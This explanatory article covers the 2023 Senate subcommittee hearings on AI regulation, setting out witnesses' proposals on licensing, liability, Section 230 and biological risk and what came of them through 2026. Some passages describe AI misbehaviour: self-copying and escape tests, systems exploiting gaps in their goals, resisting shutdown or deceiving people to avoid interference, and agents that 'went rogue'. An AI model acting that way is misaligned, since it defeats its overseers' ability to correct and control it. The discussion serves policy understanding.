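# The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley Senate hearings on AI: what the witnesses proposed and what came of it

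## The two senators and their three hearings on AI

A United States Senate subcommittee heard nine witnesses in May, July and September 2023 on how the government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build the most capable AI models. They disagreed over whether such models should need a government licence, whether rules should apply to the technology or to its uses, and how seriously to take the gravest dangers. Shortly before the last hearing, the two senators published an outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act.

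The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its remit, according to the committee's archived description, *Privacy, Technology and the Law*, covers the laws on how companies collect, protect and use commercial information. A subcommittee can call witnesses, swear them in, question them in public and print the transcript. It cannot make law, because a bill has to pass the Senate and the House of Representatives and then go to the president. A bill normally starts in the full committee in charge of its subject, which may not be Judiciary, as was the case with the senators' first AI bill. A hearing can at most put statements on the record and win over colleagues. In September, Blumenthal called the hearings a means to legislation.

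The subcommittee had eleven members, six Democrats and five Republicans. Attendance was highest at the first hearing, in May. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of that hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators present, including four from the full committee who were not on the subcommittee. The committee's July volume (2024) lists five, on a day when many members were still flying back to Washington, and its September volume (2025) lists seven.

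| Date | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University |
| 25 July 2023 | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist at the Université de Montréal; Stuart Russell, computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley |
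| 12 September 2023 | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA; Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; Woodrow Hartzog, law professor at Boston University |

The subcommittee held further hearings on AI in 2024.

### ChatGPT and the memory of social media

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies to typed requests, in November 2022. Hawley said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology was not yet widely known.

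Blumenthal opened that first hearing by playing a clip of what sounded like his voice warning about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He called the result impressive, but asked what would have happened if the same tools had produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin or of a Ukrainian surrender. In July he said that the clip had frightened a lot of people, and that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept describing AI to him as "scary".

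The hearings were motivated partly by the novelty of AI and partly by regret over social media. Blumenthal said in May that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and failed to seize the moment, and that predators and toxic content had reached children as a result. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, recalled that the government's instinct with online platforms had been to get out of the way and see what happened. Hawley was sharper in July, saying that the companies were the same ones, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and that in his time in the Senate he had heard much talk about them but seen no meaningful bill reach the floor.

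Altman thought the comparison was misleading. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check the output or ask for another version, and that the text spreads only when someone posts it elsewhere. OpenAI also had no advertising business that would give it a reason to keep people on the screen, though he would not rule out advertising in the future.

That was a fair description of the product in 2023. But the senators were talking at least as much about Congress, and the comparison has held up rather well on that point. In June 2023 Hawley told Axios, in *Scoop* (2023), that he expected rich and influential companies to "circle the wagons" against AI laws, as they had against bills on social media. In May 2026 the same subcommittee was still making the case for federal action on social media. Courts had already acted by then, and the title of that hearing, the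 Senate Judiciary Committee's *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026), refers to "landmark social media verdicts".

### What Blumenthal and Hawley wanted

Blumenthal approached AI as a law enforcer, having been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years and also a federal prosecutor. In May he proposed three principles: transparency, limits on use, and accountability. Companies would test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and buyers might get something like the nutrition label on food. The law would restrict or ban AI where the risk was extreme, for instance in some decisions about people's livelihoods. Companies and their clients would pay for the harm they caused. All three witnesses agreed to all three principles, which suggests that the principles settled little. Marcus said there was already a large consensus on such principles, but nobody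 had yet made them enforceable.

Blumenthal also worried that a regulator would be too weak. Several senators wanted a new agency for AI, and he warned them that Congress could create ten, but without money and scientific expertise, he told the company witnesses, "you guys will run circles around them". He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. By July he nonetheless supported "some kind of regulatory agency". He wanted it both to write rules and to invest in research on countermeasures against AI systems that slip out of human control. He now listed a licensing regime among the ideas gaining support in both parties. He never favoured a halt to development, because rival countries would not stop.

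Hawley had also been an attorney general, in Missouri, but he drew a different lesson about government. In May he asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb. His stated priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security. In July he said his nightmare was that one, two or three corporations would control AI and act as governments unto themselves.

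Hawley did not trust regulators with this power any more than he trusted companies. He said in May that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, a process known as regulatory capture. That left the courts, and near the end of the May hearing he asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

### Section 230 and the right to sue

Section 230, a provision of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars most lawsuits that treat an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher of something another person supplied. Senator Lindsey Graham explained the idea in May using the example of a slanderous billboard, where the person who wrote the slander is liable but the company that owns the billboard is not.

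The protection therefore depends on who made the content. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, a company loses it if it is responsible even in part for creating or developing the material. This is usually easy to decide for a comment on a website, but harder for a chatbot's answer, since the user supplies the request and the company's model produces the words. Marcus saw a fundamental difference between reproducing content and generating it. GZERO Media reported that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested much the same during oral argument. The think tank ITIF, however, urged Congress in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) to extend the protection to AI-generated content to prevent a flood of lawsuits.

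Hawley's proposal in May went beyond Section 230. He wanted Congress to create a broad federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by AI sue without waiting for an agency to act. It would also allow class actions, in which many people sue together. Someone who had received false medical or election information from an AI system could take the evidence to court.

Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal statute guaranteed people harmed by generative AI the right to sue. Altman said that plenty of other laws already let people sue over harmful technology, and that clearer laws would be good.

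Marcus objected to relying on lawsuits for two reasons. The first was that litigation can take a decade or more, which is too slow for many of the harms that concerned him. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Hawley also argued that the threat of a suit would be enough to change behaviour, giving the example of IBM facing one for $100 billion. Marcus's second reason was that existing law has gaps. He mentioned copyright and mass-produced misinformation, such as billions of false items that a foreign government might put out. This seems the stronger objection, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with an injury, and many small falsehoods can damage an election without giving any one voter much of a case. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he doubted they would be sufficient.

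Earlier that morning, Graham had asked whether the witnesses wanted liability for harm. Montgomery said IBM favoured a standard of reasonable care, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take the precautions a careful company would have taken. Blumenthal observed that such a duty would be compatible with a private right of action, and Montgomery agreed. She added that using AI does not excuse a company under present law, so a lender that discriminates because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is as responsible as one whose staff made the decision.

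Altman's puzzled question seems more reasonable in hindsight than it did at the hearing. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had tried several defences against a lawsuit without invoking Section 230. The plaintiffs had been able to sue without a new federal right to do so, though that did not mean they could win.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

When Marcus said in May that nobody knew for sure whether Section 230 covered AI, Hawley replied that Congress could easily fix that. On 14 June 2023 he and Blumenthal introduced a two-page bill, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023). It would have added an exception to Section 230 for any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by an online service. In those cases, it would have kept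 only the protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

In July Hawley described the bill as a guarantee that every American could defend their rights in court, but the text only removes a defence. It creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under some existing law. It does not include the broad private right of action that Hawley had put to Altman. If Gorsuch was right, chatbots already lacked that defence, and the bill would have changed little for them.

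The bill's critics worried more about its effect on everybody else. On 11 December 2023 ten organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which the R Street Institute (2023), one of the ten, published. Their main complaint was that the bill was too broad. It defined generative AI as a system that can produce novel text, images or other media from prompts or other data that a person provides, and they thought this could include autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers. They gave the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and uses an AI tool to sing them. The toolmaker could lose its immunity even though the libel is entirely the musician's. A user who got ChatGPT to write something defamatory and reposted it might keep his immunity, because the bill removed it only from providers. They also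 worried that a state could use the exception for state law to go after speech it disliked, such as information about abortion pills.

Most of what the letter says follows from the bill's wording. The letter's broadest claim, that a site could become liable for all its users' posts merely because it offered predictive text, is weaker, because the bill's test is whether the conduct behind the particular legal claim involved generative AI. But courts would have had to decide that case by case, and a major purpose of Section 230 is to spare websites the cost of such litigation.

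Two days later Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips committee and works only if no senator objects. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he said that a parent whose child had been urged to suicide by a chatbot could do nothing in court because of Section 230. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told Altman in May. Techdirt replied in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* that the law protects anyone who passes on another person's speech, whether or not they are a large company, but never protects a company's own speech.

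The objection came from a fellow Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, the ranking member of the Commerce Committee, where the bill had sat since June without a hearing or a vote. He first complained about the skipped procedure, then said that investors had put $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, more than 14 times the Chinese figure, and that exposing the whole industry to trial lawyers would endanger that lead. Hawley reminded him that he had once recommended the same treatment for the big technology companies. Cruz said he still liked liability, provided Congress aimed it at particular conduct. His objection was enough to stop the bill. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists it as dead, with its June 2023 referral to the Commerce Committee as the last action.

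The bill was meant to settle how Section 230 applies to AI, but this was still unclear in January 2026, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The article cites law professor Eric Goldman, who has suggested that courts may come to treat the model and the person prompting it as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

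## Should powerful AI need a government licence? Altman, Marcus and Montgomery in May

A lawsuit can only follow an injury, so several senators also wanted something that would work before a product reached the public. In May they talked a good deal about licensing, which would require a company to hold a government licence before developing or releasing certain AI systems and let the government revoke it. Graham's model was nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. Altman and Marcus agreed with him, and Montgomery mostly did not.

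News coverage focused on Altman's answer. Associated Press (2023) led its report with his statement that government intervention would be critical, and GeekWire (2023) described him as a marked contrast to past technology leaders. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

### Altman's licence and its tests

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman would create a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He would also require experts from outside both the company and the agency to audit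 the model against the stated standards.

Altman's written proposals were a little softer. In his prepared testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Under registration alone, the government would know that a model exists but could not refuse it. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the senators that June, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He pointed out that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

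Kennedy also asked in writing for a specific list of the tests a model has to pass, but Altman did not supply one. He said OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as a refusal rate for a category of risk. At other times it judged a model ready once the company's understanding of the risks had "converged" on a reasonably stable point. An internal safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors. This may be a sensible way to run a company, but a licensing agency could do little with it, because applicants need to know what counts as a pass.

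The audits were also less advanced than Altman made them sound. He told the senators that OpenAI already used independent audits before releasing a system. Marcus wrote in his testimony that, to his knowledge, the company had not yet submitted to the audits it had called important. Altman's prepared text mentions that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, could carry out certain actions autonomously. This was outside testing, but it was not an audit against stated standards because nobody had written them yet.

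### Where the line would go

A licensing law has to define which models it covers, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to attempt a definition. Altman said the easiest way was a compute threshold, which would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold would have to change over time, and might have to come down as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write.

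The capability threshold Altman preferred is hard to apply to development, which he wanted licensed as well as release. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, but it finds out what a model can do only afterwards, so it could not know in advance whether it needed a licence to begin.

When Ossoff pressed him for examples of capabilities, Altman suggested that a model might need a licence if it could help create novel biological agents, or if it could persuade or manipulate people and influence their beliefs. He was speaking off the cuff and would have preferred to follow up later. Still, the persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Senator Mazie Hirono shortly before. She had said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He replied that the licence was for later systems on the way to artificial general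 intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than for what models could do at the time. But Marcus had already told the senators about an early research paper on how opinionated language models change their users' views. If that paper was right, some existing models already met Altman's persuasion criterion when he proposed it.

Altman wanted a different framework for less capable models, to avoid slowing down start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community. He did not propose exempting them completely, since a smaller model can also do great harm. He said the heaviest obligations should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

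### Marcus and the drug regulator

Marcus was more concerned with the size of the audience. He told Kennedy that somebody had to review a product before a company released it to 100 million people. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. A company would present a safety case, meaning an argument that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge whether it had addressed enough of the dangers. A "nimble monitoring agency" would then follow the product in use and could recall it.

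Marcus told Durbin that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could handle parts of the problem, but the risks were so many, and the technology moved so fast, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation. He also wanted an international body for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, though he admitted that the diplomacy was beyond his expertise. He argued that companies would favour international rules because they would not want to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries. Altman supported global standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought that American power over the supply of advanced chips would give other countries a reason to join.

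Marcus also asked for public money for safety research, because he did not think rules alone could make the current technology safe. Developers collect and label examples of harmful content, and the system compares new requests with them. He said it does not understand harm in general, so it can miss a harmful request that looks unfamiliar. He added that nobody had good tools for detecting and labelling misinformation. He thought the systems of 2023 were poor at reasoning and planning and capable of only modest self-improvement. He told Blumenthal that much more self-improvement might come in two years or in 20. The lower figure looks better now, since an OpenAI policy paper of June 2026 reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems" (thezvi reproduces the passage in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

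### Montgomery's precision regulation

Montgomery argued for what IBM called precision regulation, which meant regulating specific uses of AI, more strictly where the risk is greater, instead of the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, although the rules for desks and aeroplanes have little to do with the wrench. She said that abandoning this approach because of chatbots would be a serious error.

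Montgomery's proposal had four parts. Riskier uses of AI should face more rules, so a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face more than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. The law should clearly define high-risk uses, partly by how severe and how likely the harm could be. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies should have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, including testing them for bias, and attest that they had done so.

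Montgomery's written testimony goes further. Under the heading of transparency, it proposes that developers be required to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. That rule would apply to the technology regardless of who uses it, so even IBM's scheme did not regulate only how AI is used.

Graham impatiently asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, and she said, "I don't think so." When he asked whether anyone should need a licence to produce these tools, she said that for some of them, "potentially, yes". Graham called AI perhaps the most transformative technology ever and could not see how it could do without an agency. Montgomery later explained to Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that she did not want to delay action on present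 harms. Coons said that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Her agreement weakened her case, because building on existing agencies is quicker only if they can do the work.

Montgomery gave Senator Cory Booker a different answer. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked whether she could imagine a nimble agency for AI alongside the existing ones. "Oh, absolutely," she said, and urged Congress to acquire the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology. She seems to have opposed an agency to license the technology but been willing to accept one that strengthened oversight of its uses.

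The best objection to precision regulation came from Hirono, who said the same AI tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and that she did not see how a law based on use would tell them apart. IBM's approach fits its own business of selling AI to companies that mostly know what they want it for, but a general-purpose chatbot has no declared use. The wrench comparison also fails, because a toolmaker is not present when somebody uses the wrench. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own service, and Altman told the senators that the company could refuse requests and detect people who generated misleading posts in bulk. It makes sense to put some duties on a company in that position.

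### One chatbot under three schemes

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot to 100 million people, built on a model about as capable as the best models of 2023.

Under Altman's scheme, the agency would first check whether the model was above the threshold. Judging by his answer to Hirono, it would not be, so the company could release it without a licence, perhaps with labels on generated images. If the model were well above the threshold, the company would need a licence, and the model would have to pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, with outside auditors checking the results. The company could lose its licence if it later broke the safety standards.

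Marcus would require a review before the company released either model to so many people, based on the size of the audience alone. The company might start with a million or 10 million users, so that problems would show up before they reached everybody. If the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice after the full release, the monitoring agency could recall it.

Under Montgomery's scheme, the company would not have to wait for general approval, but it would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine and publish information about the model. If a bank used the chatbot to help decide on loans, the bank would have to assess the chatbot's impact, test it for bias and keep monitoring it. A teenager who asked the same chatbot about suicide would get much less protection, unless Congress had listed emotional support as a high-risk use.

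Altman's proposed licence would not have covered the product that prompted the hearing. It was aimed at a danger that most of the senators had hardly begun to discuss. Marcus's proposal fit their stated worries better, but it would have been the slowest of the three and needed the most staff.

### Would a licence protect the companies that asked for it?

Leading companies asked for licensing, which raises the suspicion that they want it to keep rivals out, since the costs of complying fall hardest on newcomers. Marcus raised this concern himself. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but little changes, and only the big companies can meet the requirements. Hawley distrusted agencies for a similar reason.

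The claim about who asked for licensing is only half true. OpenAI did, but IBM, a much older company, argued against a licensing agency at the same hearing. Still, one exchange showed how regulatory capture might start. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend qualified people. A new agency would need experts, and many of them would have to come from the companies it regulated.

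The claim about costs is stronger. A small firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of tests, audits and lawyers, and Altman conceded that OpenAI could handle a burden that a smaller company could not. He replied, reasonably, that only models above the threshold would need a licence. Few companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway, he told Booker. A licence application would probably cost little by comparison.

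But the threshold may not exempt small firms for long. Altman said that a compute threshold might have to fall as methods improved, and a lower threshold would cover more firms. In his written answers he listed the burden on smaller firms among the questions still open. Open-source models are harder to regulate because an agency can revoke a licence but cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The agency might therefore refuse to license powerful open models at all, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones.

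Even if the rule did favour the leading companies, that alone would not be enough reason for Congress to reject it. Approval rules for medicines and aircraft are also costly for newcomers, and few people would want to do without them. These are useful precedents, but a drug company tests a medicine for a stated condition, while a chatbot's maker cannot list everything people will use it for. This is why the missing list of tests matters. An agency that could not write its own list would probably adopt whatever the leading companies already did, and the rule would then favour those companies, as the critics say.

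Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman said that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. The answer made Altman look disinterested, and Marcus, sitting next to him, vouched for the sincerity of his fears. But it does little to answer the critique, because a company can gain from a rule even if its chief executive owns no shares. Marcus had also said that OpenAI began with a promise to be free of the need for financial return and was now largely beholden to Microsoft. In June 2026 the Miami Herald carried a report that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for an initial public offering.

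### What Altman has asked for since

Two years after the hearing, Altman argued against a licence. That does not fit the simplest version of the capture theory, that he wanted a licence to keep competitors out. If that had been his motive, he should have kept asking for one as the competition grew.

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The question was loaded, and much of his answer was about data, chips and infrastructure, but he did not mention that he had once proposed a form of prior approval himself. When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses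 said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

When Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether it was enough for companies to regulate themselves, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. He added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with Klobuchar that rules should depend on the risk, which was close to what Montgomery had recommended in 2023.

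By June 2026 Altman had settled on a position in between. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. It also called for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models, according to a comment that thezvi quotes. But Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that he would oppose any requirement for government approval before release. He also did not want test results to oblige companies to change their products.

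The White House had just taken a similar but voluntary approach. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to hand over models for testing for up to 30 days before full release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called this a stark contradiction of the order. The episode suggests that the government can withdraw a model even without a licensing system, and that refusing to create one may only mean that the company does not know the rules beforehand.

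Altman changed his position again that summer. In July, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, as Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "alignment-evaluation gates", which are checks a model must pass before deployment to show that it behaves as its makers intend.

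This is much closer to what Altman proposed in 2023, and it revived the old suspicion about OpenAI's motives. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that a well-resourced lab already does everything on the list, so the law would cost OpenAI little, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. That is a fair description of who would pay, but it is less convincing as an account of motive, since OpenAI was also asking for a legal duty to report the kind of incident it had just had. If a government agency decided whether a model passed the gate, the gate would effectively be a licence, which Altman had been arguing against in June.

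## Biological misuse and loss of control: Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July

Altman had proposed a licence aimed at future systems and at dangers that most senators hardly discussed in May. The July witnesses put those dangers first. They feared misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. They also feared loss of control, in which the system pursues an aim its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Amodei spoke mostly about misuse and Russell mostly about control, while Bengio worried about both. A safeguard against one may do little about the other, since closing a terrorist's account does not help if the harm comes from the model itself.

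### Amodei's forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, loss of privacy and misinformation had already arrived. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, as systems began to act on their own, people might struggle to control them, and at the extreme such systems could threaten humanity. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks because they were near and severe.

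Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is not on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei thought this helped keep people safe. Anthropic and the experts tested whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably.

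Amodei described this at what he called "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He did not tell them how many experts had taken part, how they had scored the answers, or how people would have done with only a search engine. Anthropic published a little more the next day, including that the experts had spent over 150 hours on the work. Secrecy is reasonable here, since a full account could help someone who intends harm, but it left the senators relying on Amodei's word and on unnamed officials who had found the results disquieting. Such studies were not unusual by then. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, told a Senate forum that December that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models with leading developers since February.

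Amodei reached 2026 by extrapolation. He measured progress roughly by multiplying three things: the number of chips used to train a model, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of the chips, which doubled every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which doubled about every year. Multiplied together, these give growth of between 6 and 20 times a year. That figure measures the inputs to a model, though, and doesn't show when a particular skill will appear. Amodei said there was a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, and only if nobody added safeguards. Near the end of the hearing he told Hawley to aim for 2025 and 2026, with perhaps some chance of 2024.

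Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models, which a thief could copy from a company's servers. He also asked it to require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders and government security experts, with further checks during training. Finally, he asked it to fund the science of measurement, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hawley was most interested in the supply chain, and asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Amodei replied that new American chip plants might take five to seven years, longer than his forecast allowed.

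Of Amodei's three requests, the one for measurement was probably the most important. Without good tests, he said, the whole regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. Blumenthal had heard of a company that used graduate students where Anthropic had used world-class experts, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticise the other company. He agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but cared more that the rules could change, because a test that looks reliable can later prove unreliable.

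Amodei has since asked, at least for a time, for something much weaker than a test that models have to pass. In a June 2025 New York Times article, he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and proposed a national transparency standard, under which companies would publish how they test their models.

### What happened when the forecast fell due

The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Slightly before that, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, though it did not claim that the model could. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, and also said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio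 chaired, noted that several developers had strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help.

Independent researchers got mixed results. For *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues wrote difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, which require knowledge that textbooks leave out. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This is close to Amodei's prediction about knowledge.

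*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of laboratory work rather than question answering. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of real laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the trial was too small to be sure of that.

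Amodei was roughly right about what the models would know, but the best trial of what novices can do with that knowledge did not support the worst of his forecast. The trial used models from the very beginning of the period his forecast covered, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The absence of an attack would not refute him either, because his warning assumed that nobody added safeguards, and companies did add them.

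### Bengio's four factors

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said he had once thought human-level AI was a few decades to a century away, but now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. He was most worried that it could arrive within five years, because governments would probably need longer to prepare.

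He explained loss of control by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in a contract, so one party can follow its wording but defeat its purpose. An AI system may similarly exploit whatever its designers forgot to include in its goal. It may also resist being switched off, without any wish to survive for its own sake, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

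Bengio wanted governments to look at four factors: access, alignment, intellectual power and scope of action. A system that designs medicines, which he noted could also design weapons, illustrates all four. Access is who may use the system, whether any customer or only licensed laboratories. Alignment is whether it does what the chemist means. Its intellectual power depends on its algorithms, computing and data, so a government could restrict the most sensitive biological data. Scope of action is what the system can do with its answer. A person has to act on the design if the system can only display it, but may not be needed if the system can order materials and hire people.

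Bengio called these choke points. He thought nobody knew how to guarantee alignment, but the idea is useful because a government can still work on the other three. Scope looks like the easiest to limit, but companies have since expanded it because customers value an agent that can browse, buy things and write code more than one that only talks.

Bengio asked for national and international rules, with licences for people and organisations, independent audits and a ban on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted the world to spend at least as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. Because some people would ignore any rule, he asked for research on countermeasures against rogue AI. He would spread that research across several secure, non-profit laboratories in allied countries, so that no single government would hold all the defences if it stopped being democratic.

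Bengio told Blumenthal that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He referred to his calculations but did not present them. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated this in 2023, though the case for countermeasures does not depend on the number. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains and predicts instead of acting, partly as a check on systems that act.

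### Should companies release large models openly?

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Bengio's most immediate advice was to stop releasing more large pretrained models to the public. Training one might cost $100 million, but anyone who downloads it can cheaply adapt it, for instance into an election troll. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software.

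Amodei's position was narrower. He thought small and medium-sized open models were fine and that even the largest ones released so far carried limited risks, but he was concerned about the next few years. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, change it or cut off a user, but it can do none of this once the model is on other people's computers. Russell raised liability, saying that a warning label would not excuse a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets if somebody built a bomb with it.

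Nobody on the panel represented supporters of open models, though Bengio had advocated open source throughout his career. Supporters argue that outsiders can study an open model, that small firms and universities can build on it without permission, and that openness prevents a few companies from keeping the technology to themselves, an outcome Hawley himself feared. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

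The dispute is over how much an open model adds to what people could already do. In 2023 open models probably added little. But nobody can recall a model after release, so waiting for proof of harm means accepting at least one irreversible mistake. That favours caution for the most capable models, but hardly applies to the rest. Bengio recognised that his licences could concentrate power, so he proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations should have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding or public aims.

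### Russell and the King Midas problem

Russell had spent a decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he saw a danger in any AI system that pursues a fixed objective its designers have specified badly. King Midas made the same mistake when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, because that included his food. A capable system might gather resources, deceive people or prevent them from interfering in order to achieve the objective it was given.

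Russell's example was social media, where algorithms are designed to get clicks. He argued that they learned to do this by making users more extreme and therefore more predictable. This is plausible, but he supported it with theory and simulation. He complained that the companies would not share the data for a large-scale test. He had negotiated with one platform for three years before it pulled out.

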